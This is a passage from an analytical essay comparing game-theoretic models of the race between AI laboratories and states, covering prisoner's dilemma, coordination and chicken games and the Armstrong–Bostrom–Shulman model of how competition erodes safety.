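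In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models this situation with three laboratories, each of which adds its own hazard to a shared total. A laboratory's chance of winning rises with its head start, from one in three when all three are level to 55% when it is a year ahead of two level rivals. When they are level, arriving a month earlier raises a laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.75%, of which 2.5 points come from better odds of winning and the rest from getting the money sooner. The laboratory therefore keeps speeding up until each month saved adds 0.0275 to the total hazard. It counts only the danger to itself, which is a third of the harm to the three laboratories.

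Gan chose the value of a head start to make the laboratories race at an assumed speed, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than measure it. The model also assumes that a company loses only its business in a catastrophe, which amounts to *L* = 0. Owners who also counted the loss of their own lives would slow down sooner.

### The careful developer

So far, disaster has been assumed to be equally likely whoever wins. But A may believe that it is more careful than B and that winning would prevent a more dangerous system from being built. On that belief, the added risk from racing is negative, so both sides of the condition favour racing. The case for racing is then stronger if the disaster would be worse, and A should race even if *e* = 0 and it has no interest in winning for its own sake.

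Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and sets it at *D* times the difference between the two developers' chances of building an aligned system. If a state puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, and the loss from a disaster, *D*, is 100, the premium is 10. That is enough to cover its whole investment, so it would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. The people most afraid of disaster then have the strongest reason to hurry. By Tan's account, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their pace by claiming to pay more attention to safety than their rivals, which cannot be true of all of them.

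Being safer than the rival isn't enough to make this defence work. Suppose only the first system matters, and B's system carries a 20% risk. A's system carries a 5% risk if A goes slowly and 15% if it races, and racing raises A's chance of finishing first from 0.2 to 0.5. If A goes slowly, the total risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%. If it races, the total is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 20% = 17.5%. A is safer than B at either speed, but racing still adds half a percentage point to the total risk because it makes A's own system so much riskier. Racing would reduce the total only if A kept its system's risk below 14% while doing so.

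The case for A racing also depends on B not cutting corners in response. If A can race at a 10% risk, the total risk falls from 17% to 15%. But if B reacts to the closer competition by letting its own risk rise from 20% to 24%, the total returns to 17%.

If B finishes its dangerous system a year after A wins, A has only postponed the risk, unless it can stop B, protect everyone from B's system or help B make it safe. A may be able to help B without winning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about alignment. They cite the American decision during the Cold War to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A careful developer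 that can publish its alignment methods has less need to win, although it may need to stay near the frontier to discover methods worth publishing.

In Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, the United States should race now so that later, when the systems are most dangerous, it can use part of a "healthy lead" to work on alignment. Racing early would add some risk, but the later work could reduce risk by more. Rendall and colleagues reply that he is assuming China would not start a preventive war as the United States pulled ahead, and that the United States could afterwards either intimidate China into a safety agreement or disarm it without unacceptable consequences. He is also assuming that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

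The lead would also have to be long enough for the leader to slow down without losing it. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause for about 12 months before a follower that began six months behind overtakes it. That figure is close to an assumption, because a 12-month catch-up time is one of the model's inputs. And a single American company cannot use America's lead over China to slow down, because its American rivals would pass it first. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs somebody who can slow all the American companies at once.

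### What winning is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for much of their argument that AGI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but they doubt that arriving first would be enough. The most advanced system might be able to dominate a rival fifteen levels of capability behind it but not one a single level behind. Large leads are hard to build if each advance takes more resources than the last. Followers can also copy the leader, either by training their own models on its model's outputs, a technique called distillation, or by stealing the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level can reliably keep out the most capable states. A state that was about to lose for good might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

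If this is right, *e* is smaller than racers suppose. At *e* = 0.2 and five percentage points of added risk, A should race only if disaster is hardly worse than never building the system. If B advances partly by stealing A's work, A's restraint also slows B, so A might have a 0.35 chance of winning if it goes slowly, instead of 0.2. In the main example, A should then race only if *L* is at most 1.6, instead of 3.7.

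The best reply is that AI may soon do most AI research, and a lead of a few months could then become enormous before anyone had time to copy the leader. Better security would help the leader too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a rapid takeoff would also make it more likely that nobody kept control of the leading system. This seems right. A takeoff of this kind raises both *e* and the risk, but if B is going to cause one anyway, A's choice still depends on how much of the risk A would add.

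The choice also depends on who would be harmed by losing the race, and how much. For a company, the loss is mostly commercial. In Gan's main example, the winner gets four times as much as each loser, so *e* is 0.75 for the company. For the company's customers, *e* could be close to zero, because they may not care which of three similar laboratories comes first.

A government has more to fear, because it may expect an authoritarian rival to abolish free elections or make its own rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. On the scale used here, the slogan means that *e* is above 1 + *L*, so a rival's safe victory is worse than the disaster. Someone who believes this should race at almost any added risk. But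 this is a very strong claim if the disaster could be human extinction. People can outlive a tyranny and might one day overthrow it, though a regime with superintelligent police would be harder to overthrow than any in history. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, in which case the public's payoff from its own side's victory is also lower than 1.

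*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that racers treat losing as certain and immediate, and disaster as possible and distant. The paper calls it rational for a risk-averse racer to prioritize avoiding the certain loss. In the example, however, losing is not certain, since its probability is 72% if A goes slowly and 42.5% if it races. The disaster is also no more distant than losing, because the same system that decides the race could cause it. A racer who averages over the outcomes has to use the actual probability of each loss, and risk aversion is normally a reason to give the worst outcome more weight.

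### Whether the rival really would race regardless

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other main objection is to the premise that B is certain to race no matter what A does. They take no stand on whether A should race if the premise is true. In their payoff tables, A does better by racing, since holding back against a racing rival scores 0 and racing scores 1, even after they lowered the score for racing to account for its dangers. But they also note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, which the tables do not fully capture. They reject the premise because A's racing gives B more reason to fear losing and makes B more likely to conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. A government that races because it expects its rival to race can therefore cause the rival to do so.

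We can estimate this roughly using the main example with *L* = 2. Against a rival that is certain to race, A expects 0.21 from racing and 0.124 from going slowly. Suppose that if A's restraint persuaded B, both would go slowly, leaving a 2% risk and an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.548 to A. If B is certain to race whenever A does, A should hold back as long as its restraint has a better than one-in-five chance of persuading B. "They would probably race anyway" is therefore a weaker argument than it sounds, since A should still hold back even if there is a 75% chance that B would race anyway.

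Rendall and colleagues say it is far from clear that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This is reasonable evidence against an all-out race between governments, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did. This matters because A's chance of winning depends on how fast B moves, whatever B's reasons.

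The usual argument against restraint by one side is that it hands the race to the other. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that paused alone might waste years of effort and fall behind its competitors without making anyone safer. It is plausible that the company would lose work and fall behind, but its pause would fail to make anyone safer only if its racing had added no risk.

A's restraint could also lead B to speed up to secure an easy victory. In Gan's model, the response depends on the number of laboratories and the size of the prize relative to what every surviving laboratory keeps. If one of three laboratories slows down slightly, the other two slow down when the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up when it is less. With two laboratories, the same formula implies that B always slows down a little when A does, because with A further behind, B gains less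 from each extra month of lead and has more to lose in a disaster.

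## When both sides choose, and why mutual racing can be an equilibrium

Now suppose the rival hasn't decided either. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and each knows that the other faces the same decision. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a simple model of this situation. In it, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or at a faster pace that gives less priority to reducing risk.

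### RAND's one-shot game

The two countries simultaneously make a single choice about whether to race, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The country that develops it receives *A* and the other receives *B*, which is normally smaller. (These payoffs are unrelated to developers A and B.) If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one races, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is below one half.

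If one or both countries race, each bears an expected loss of *c*. A *c* of 1 could stand for a 5% added chance of losing 20 or a 0.1% added chance of losing 1,000. Abraham and colleagues also include the misuse of AI and instability between great powers in *c*, so it covers more than misalignment.

| One country's expected payoff | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
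| Race | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

To find the best reply to a rival who holds back, subtract the top entry in the first column from the bottom one. The result is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. Call the first part *g*, so that

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

This is the competitive gain from racing, which equals the improvement in a country's chance of being first multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If the rival holds back, racing is therefore better than holding back when *g* is larger than *c*. In the second column, where the rival races, the same subtraction gives *g* alone, because the rival has already caused the loss *c*, which appears in both entries.

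Take *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2. Then *g* is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and the two possible games look like this:

| One country's expected payoff | *c* = 1, rival holds back | *c* = 1, rival races | *c* = 3, rival holds back | *c* = 3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 7 | 4.2 | 7 | 2.2 |
| Race | 7.8 | 6 | 5.8 | 4 |

At *c* = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the best reply to both restraint (7.8 rather than 7) and racing (6 rather than 4.2), so both countries race and get 6 each, although each would get 7 if neither raced. At *c* = 3 it is a coordination game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. A country should now hold back if it expects the other to hold back (7 rather than 5.8), but should still race if it expects the other to race (4 rather than 2.2). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

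Because *g* is a product, it can be small for two reasons. If *x* were 0.4, speed would hardly help, and *g* would be 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if *B* were 8, because second place would be nearly as good as first. In both cases the game at *c* = 1 would be a coordination game, so a country could think the danger modest and still see no reason to race against a rival who holds back.

The best outcome for the two countries together doesn't depend on *g*. If neither races, their payoffs add up to 14. If either or both race, the total is 14 − 2*c*, because the changes in their chances of being first again cancel. Even at *c* = 0.1, either country would gain 1.7 by racing alone, but the pair would lose 0.2. This assumes the prize is worth as much if it comes later. If waiting reduced each country's payoff by more than *c*, the pair would do better by racing together.

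The governments' *c* leaves out losses to people in other countries. Those losses, however large, don't affect which game the governments are playing unless the governments care about them.

### The belief above which racing is best

In the coordination game, a country has to guess. Let *q* be its estimate of the probability that the rival will race. Racing gains *g* − *c* if the rival holds back and *g* if it races, so the expected gain is

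(1 − *q*)(*g* − *c*) + *qg* = *g* − (1 − *q*)*c*.

This is positive when *q* is above 1 − *g*/*c*. With *g* = 1.8 and *c* = 3, the threshold is 40%. When *q* is exactly 40%, holding back is worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 5.08, and racing is worth the same, 0.6 × 5.8 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.08.

So two countries can race even though each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Suppose each government thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is determined to race and a 70% chance that it is equally cautious. If cautious governments always held back, *q* would be 30% and both should hold back. But each may worry that a cautious rival will end up racing anyway. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of that, *q* rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%, and racing becomes its best choice. Its rival can work this out, and then has more reason to race too. This can happen even if both governments are cautious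 and neither is mistaken about the danger.

A country with no idea what its rival will do might assume a 50% chance that the rival will race. It should then race unless *c* is more than twice *g*, which is 3.6 in the example. At *c* = 3, both countries would be better off if neither raced, but a country that assumes even odds should still race.

This is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on countries being able to verify what the other is doing. In the coordination game, verification can be imperfect, because it only has to bring *q* below the threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma at *c* = 1, even perfect verification would achieve nothing by itself, since a country certain of its rival's restraint would still get 7.8 by racing and 7 by holding back. The payoffs would have to change as well. For example, if an agreement to share the benefits raised *B* from 4 to 7, *g* would fall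 to 0.9 and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Repeating the choice over many rounds can also make restraint stable, as in a second model from RAND.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

The larger *c* is, the surer a country must be that its rival will race before it should race too. It must be more than 90% sure at *c* = 18 and more than 99% sure at *c* = 180. But a country that is certain its rival will race should race however large *c* is. At *c* = 1,000, for example, mutual racing gives each country −993, while a country that holds back as its rival races gets −994.8. Racing is better by 1.8, so mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

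Caring about a gain of 1.8 may seem odd in such circumstances, partly because subtracting *c* from the prize implies that a country could suffer the catastrophe and still enjoy being first. If the catastrophe destroys the prize, the gain counts only when there is no catastrophe, so a 50% risk would halve it to 0.9. The gain stays positive unless catastrophe is certain.

The equilibrium holds because a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues note among their limitations that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Let *c* be the loss when one country races and *k* the further loss when the second joins in. Racing against a rival that races then gains *g* − *k* instead of *g*, so mutual racing stops being an equilibrium when *k* is larger than *g*. With *c* = 3 and *k* = 2, two racers get 2 each. A country that holds back against a racer gets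 2.2, and holding back is better whatever the rival does.

| With *g* = 1.8 | Second racer adds less than 1.8 | Second racer adds more than 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First racer adds less than 1.8 | Prisoner's dilemma: both race | Chicken: one races and the other holds back |
| First racer adds more than 1.8 | Coordination game: both race or neither does | Neither races |

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the AI version, each country most wants to be the only racer, but would rather give way than have both race. Abraham and colleagues regard this game as unrealistic for AGI, because in their model it requires the slower country to be more likely to come first. If the second racer adds its own danger, the game can be chicken without that assumption.

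A smaller *k* still affects the threshold. If *c* = 3 and *k* = 1, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, but a country should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to race, instead of more than 40%.

The size of *k* depends on whose system could cause the disaster. If only one system will ever exist, and it would be equally risky whichever country built it, *k* is zero. But suppose each country that races builds its own system, each system has an independent 15% risk of causing the disaster, and the disaster is a loss of 20. The expected loss is then 3 if one country races and 5.55 if both do, since the combined risk is 27.75%, so *k* is 2.55 and neither should race. With these stakes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if each system's risk is below 9%, and holding back is dominant if it is between 10% and 90%. The coordination game, which most of the literature treats as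 the hopeful alternative to the prisoner's dilemma, arises only between 9% and 10% and above 90%, where disaster is nearly certain if either country races.

The two columns of RAND's table also explain why RAND finds that a large shared cost makes restraint possible, while Tan finds that a shared risk cancels and deters nobody. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate, which puts a country in the right-hand column, where *c* cancels. RAND also considers the left-hand column, where *c* doesn't cancel. The two results are consistent, and both assume that the second racer adds no risk. The remaining disagreement is over whether the rival is certain to keep racing, a premise that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject.

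### Four outcomes when one side is ahead

The countries in the RAND model are equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), one state, the frontrunner, starts ahead of the other, the laggard. Each can race or pause, and the first to build superintelligence wins. Pausing means taking the time to build safely, and one of the states still wins even if both pause.

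The paper's payoffs fit the scale used so far, with *W* in place of *e* and *C* in place of *L*. A winner that raced causes a disaster with probability 15%, while a winner that paused never causes one. Only the winner's system affects the risk of disaster, but a second racer still adds risk because it sometimes wins when a state that paused would have won. In the main scenario, with two evenly matched rivals, the risk is 12.3% if one races and 15% if both do.

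In that scenario, racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5, so a level rival goes from a 50% chance to 82%. Call this multiplier *m*, and let *u* be a state's chance of losing when both go at the same pace. The authors derive two thresholds for each state, which come to the following. A state should pause if its rival pauses when

*L* > (*e*/0.15) × (1 − 1/*m*) × *u* − 1,

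and it should pause even if its rival races when

*L* > (0.85*e*/0.15) × (*m* − 1) × *u* − 1.

Both thresholds rise with *u*. A state that is likely to lose gains more from speeding up, so only a worse disaster will deter it. With *e* = 1, which is the authors' winner-takes-all case, the first threshold is about 5.2*u* − 1 and the second about 19.7*u* − 1. Putting in three different leads gives these outcomes:

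| Frontrunner's chance at equal pace | Both race | Both race or both pause | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *L* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 75% | *L* below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | never | above 3.9 |
| 90% | *L* below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. Trust is the coordination game again, and Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma. In Safe Harmony, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, though in RAND's table it always is.

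Subversion, in which the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, cannot arise in a model where the two sides are equal. Suppose the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning at equal pace and *L* is 2. If only the laggard races, the frontrunner still wins safely two-thirds of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.57, compared with 0.47 if it races too, so it does better by pausing even though the laggard is certain to race. The laggard races because it gets 0.18 by racing and only 0.10 by pausing. The frontrunner's pause cuts the risk of disaster from 15% to 5%, and all of the remaining risk comes from the laggard. For anyone outside the race, 5% is much better than 15% but still worse than a mutual pause, which has zero risk in the model.

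The authors say that Preemption is dominant when the rivals are nearly level, because they are then most tempted to cut corners, but their formulas support this only in part. Mutual racing is an equilibrium over the widest range of *L*, up to 8.9, when the states are level. But the range in which it is the only equilibrium is wider when the frontrunner has a moderate lead. At *L* = 2, two level rivals could settle on a mutual pause, while a laggard with a one-in-four chance would race whatever the frontrunner did, and the frontrunner would then race too.

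A smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier. If *e* falls to 0.7, two evenly matched rivals are in the coordination game when *L* is between 0.8 and 5.9, and both pause when *L* is higher. The paper caps *e* at 1, although many people who favour racing would put it higher. At *e* = 2, the two thresholds rise to 4.2 and 18.7 under the same formulas.

More uncertainty also lowers the thresholds. When the uncertainty parameter is doubled, racing improves a state's odds by a factor of only 2.1, and the thresholds for level rivals fall to 0.8 and 2.2. The paper describes this parameter as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. But somebody always wins in the equations, so the parameter measures how much luck, rather than speed, determines who comes first.

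The 15% is a rough assumption. The paper's footnote cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Those figures don't measure how much of the danger comes from racing, and the model also assumes zero risk after a pause. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, level rivals would need an *L* of 2.9 rather than 1.6 before a mutual pause could hold.

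Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable pause is becoming more plausible because people now think losing control of AI would be worse. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern spread quickly in 2023 and 2024, but most of it is about researchers and the American public. The laggard is the hardest state to persuade, according to the paper's formulas. With a 75% frontrunner, the leader is willing to join a mutual pause at almost any *L*, whereas the laggard needs an *L* of 2.9. If China is the laggard, Chinese opinion matters more than American opinion. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until it can be built safely, but readers can check the derivations themselves.

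### The dispute over which game it is

The AI race is popularly described as a prisoner's dilemma, but it is one only if a country would race even when it knew that its rival would not. It isn't enough that everyone would be safer if everyone slowed down, because that is also true in a coordination game. The New Indian Express' *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice* calls the race a textbook prisoner's dilemma, because every laboratory and every government would be safer if all of them slowed down and none can risk coming second. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, uses the dilemma to explain why sensible proposals for a pause may fail. But he also says that the United States has no reason to charge ahead at full speed even if it cannot reach an agreement with China. If he means that restraint would serve American interests, the game he describes is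 not a prisoner's dilemma.

Some researchers assume payoffs that already determine whether racing is rational. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. One scenario, about a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, stipulates that the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival obeys the limits. That stipulation is reasonable in a test question, but it is not evidence about AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, between the United States and China. In his version the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other, although cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

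Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the fullest case for a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions of those who advocate racing, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea even when the rival holds back. A system that could defeat any army could also escape its makers' control or let the few people who controlled it overthrow their own government, and a rival that saw it being developed would have good reason to attack before it was finished.

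The last point is a problem for the plan to build up a lead and use it to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons China might not attack an American project: it doesn't understand what is at stake, it doesn't know how far the project has got, or it thinks it has a good chance of winning. If China doesn't understand the stakes, America has little reason to race. A project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. The remaining possibility is a close race, in which America would have no lead to use for safety.

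Their argument is a strong reply to someone who shares those assumptions, but a weaker one to someone who doesn't. A government that expects only a moderate economic or military edge from AI has less to gain by racing, but also less reason to fear a pre-emptive war or a coup. Whether racing alone is worse than mutual restraint would then depend on the sizes of *g* and *c*.

Katzke and Futerman also claim that verification could be far from perfect and still support cooperation, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In their illustrative table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. The other two entries seem to be swapped. As printed, a state that cooperates with a racer gets 2 and the racer gets 0, which would make cooperating better whatever the rival does and contradict the text. If those two entries are switched back, a state should cooperate as long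 as it thinks the chance of its rival cooperating is more than one in nine.

Another example in the same paper suggests a much more demanding standard for verification. In it, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence and that China has a 20% chance of building one if America does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. Since a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance, it builds. By the same reasoning, it would build whenever it put the chance of China going ahead above 10%. Both countries could prefer mutual restraint here, and verification would still have to be very good. This example differs from the table in how bad it is to lose. Not everyone considers domination as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere.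 He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion with simpler assumptions. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. If someone does and the system is aligned, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If it is misaligned, both get −*L*. A side that builds alone with a risk *r* of misalignment therefore expects (1 − *r*) − *rL*, which is better than 0 only if *r* is below 1/(1 + *L*). Above that risk, the game is a stag hunt. A developer with no rival would face the same cutoff, so in this model the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a sole developer would want to take the gamble.

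The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that restraint cannot work unless the risk of disaster is well above 50%. Ash's reasoning is that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but building a dangerous AI is the same act as "firing" it, so the loser has no chance to retaliate. The essay answers that the cutoff is 50% only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. The cutoff falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay adds that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run two of the companies in the race, have both put the risk at 10% or more. This is a good answer to Ash's figure. His point about retaliation also matters less than he thinks, because players in a stag hunt don't need the threat of retaliation to prefer restraint.

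His worry about a rival building in secret is harder to dismiss. The essay is right that how bad it is to lose doesn't affect which game the two sides are playing, but it greatly affects how much trust they need. With a 20% risk and *L* = 9, the game is a stag hunt. If losing has the essay's payoff of −1, a side should race when it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above 56%. If losing is as bad as disaster, at −9, that threshold falls to 20%. Both sides would still prefer a mutual pause, but it would be much harder to rely on one. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties, which the essay quotes, is mainly about this problem of trust. He thinks that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting, and that each side's fear of the other doing so would make the agreement unstable.

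The essay also assumes that the loser's system is harmless, because the winner's system would stop it. A commenter on the essay points out that if a loser's misaligned system could also cause the disaster, mutual restraint could be the only equilibrium over a range of high risks. A large *k* has the same effect in the extended RAND game.

These writers also disagree about what happens if both sides hold back. In the essay, nobody builds the system. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, somebody still builds it, but more safely. The difference matters when the risk is low. Suppose racing carries a 2% risk, *L* is 9 and a rival's safe success is still worth 0.4. A race between equals is then worth about 0.5 to each, so both would rather race than never have the technology, and the game is not a dilemma of any kind. But if the alternative is to build the system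 safely a few years later, both may prefer to wait, because that would be worth 0.7 to each before allowing for the delay.

The same race can be a different game for different players. Suppose two equal developers could build safely by going slowly, that racing brings a 5% risk, and that *e* = 0.8 and *x* = 0.2. Racing alone is then better than mutual restraint if *L* is below about 4. Two companies that count only their own business losses, with *L* near 0, are in a prisoner's dilemma, while two governments that count their citizens' lives, with *L* = 10, are in a coordination game. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be right about the companies, and their critics right about the governments. If so, two governments that trusted each other would still have to restrain their own companies.

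Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish developer. She concedes that this is hard to get across, because the companies say they are racing and are going fast. But people also race in a coordination game when they expect others to, so we cannot infer from the behaviour alone which game the companies are in. A better test is to ask whether a developer would still go fast if it knew its rivals had stopped. Someone who answers yes must believe that racing adds little risk, that a disaster would not be much worse than losing, or that being first is worth a great deal.

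If the answer is no, each side's choice depends on what it believes the other will do, and politicians can change those beliefs by what they say. Rendall and colleagues observe that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and they warn that this could goad Beijing into one. In a prisoner's dilemma such talk would make no difference, because Beijing would race anyway. In the coordination game with *c* = 3, Beijing would switch to racing if the talk raised its estimate of the chance that America will race from 35% to 45%.

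## How much safety racers give up

So far we have assumed that each developer either races or holds back. Real developers can choose anything in between. They can test a new model for a week or for a year, and move any share of their computing power from safety research to the next model. To see how much safety they give up under competition, we have to find the point at which no developer gains by cutting safety a little more.

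*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that point for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and several later papers build on its model.

### Capability minus safety

Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The outcome depends only on the winner's system, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

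Giving up all safety adds one point to a team's score, so µ, the skill gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team that takes no precautions makes up only a tenth of that gap. If µ is 0.1, skill hardly matters, and the outcome depends mostly on how much safety each team gives up.

A team gets 1 from its own success, 0 from a disaster and 1 − *e* from a rival's success. These are the earlier payoffs with *L* set to 0, so *e* = 1 here means that losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

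Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so we can look for a level of safety *s* that they all choose. Each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

The cut changes the winner only if this team would otherwise have come second, less than ε behind the leader. The chance that the top two teams are that close is *n*ε/µ, and the chance that this team is in second place is 1/*n*. Its chance of winning therefore rises by ε/µ, however many teams there are. Taking the win from a rival that would have succeeded with probability *s* is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε × *se*/µ.

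The harm arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. It has then added ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected harm is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting as long as the gain exceeds the cost. The gain shrinks as *s* falls, because winning is worth less when it is more likely to end in disaster. They stop when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, the gain never exceeds the cost and every team chooses complete safety.

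With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, suppose both teams choose a safety level of 0.9. A team that cuts its level by 0.01 gains 0.006 from a better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from a higher risk of disaster, so both cut. At 0.75 the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so the teams stop cutting, with a 25% risk of disaster. With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. Each extra team lowers safety because it makes every team less likely to win, and so less concerned about how dangerous its own system would be, not because it makes cutting safety more rewarding.

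Because all the teams cut safety by the same amount, the most capable team still wins. In the two-team race, each team has an expected payoff of 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. The teams give up a quarter of the prize's expected value without changing anyone's chance of winning, and everyone outside the race faces the same 25% risk of disaster.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that *e* = 1. In the model, *e* is the loss from a rival's win as a fraction of the distance between success and disaster. That distance is 1 + *L* on the scale used earlier, so we should divide the earlier *e* by 1 + *L* before putting it into the formulas. A team with *e* = 1 and *L* = 9 on the earlier scale has an *e* of 0.1 in the model. In a race between two or five such teams, every team would choose complete safety.

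### What the teams know about each other

Now let each team learn its own capability *x*, but nobody else's. Armstrong and colleagues find that it then chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Weaker teams choose less safety, because they are unlikely to win without it. With two teams and *e* = 1, each chooses half its capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 1.0 when µ = 1.5, so average safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses a fifth of its capability. The winner's capability averages 1.25, which gives a risk of 75%.

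If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. To catch the leader, the runner-up must choose a safety level Δ lower than the leader's. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it, where *s* is the leader's safety, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*.

At that level of safety, the runner-up has no reason to overtake, so the leader chooses it and wins. If the gap is larger than *e*, the leader chooses complete safety. With two teams, the gap averages 0.5 and the risk is about 52%. With five, the gap averages 0.25 and the risk is 75%. Two teams with no gap between them would cut safety to zero.

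| Risk of disaster, µ = 1.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows its own | 50% | 75% | 18% | 12% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 52% | 75% | 7% | 15% |

Knowledge raises the risk in every column. A team that doesn't know its strength has a reason to be careful, because it may turn out to be strong and cutting corners would endanger a win it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak lacks that reason. Stronger teams also cut safety, to stay ahead of rivals just behind them. With two teams and *e* = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety of only 0.75, the same level chosen by teams that don't know their strength.

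When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, even between strong teams. When each of two teams knows only its own capability, the danger arises only if both are weak. Public knowledge is therefore much more dangerous if skill matters a lot. At µ = 4 and *e* = 1, the risk is 8% when each team knows only its own capability and 23% when each also knows the other's.

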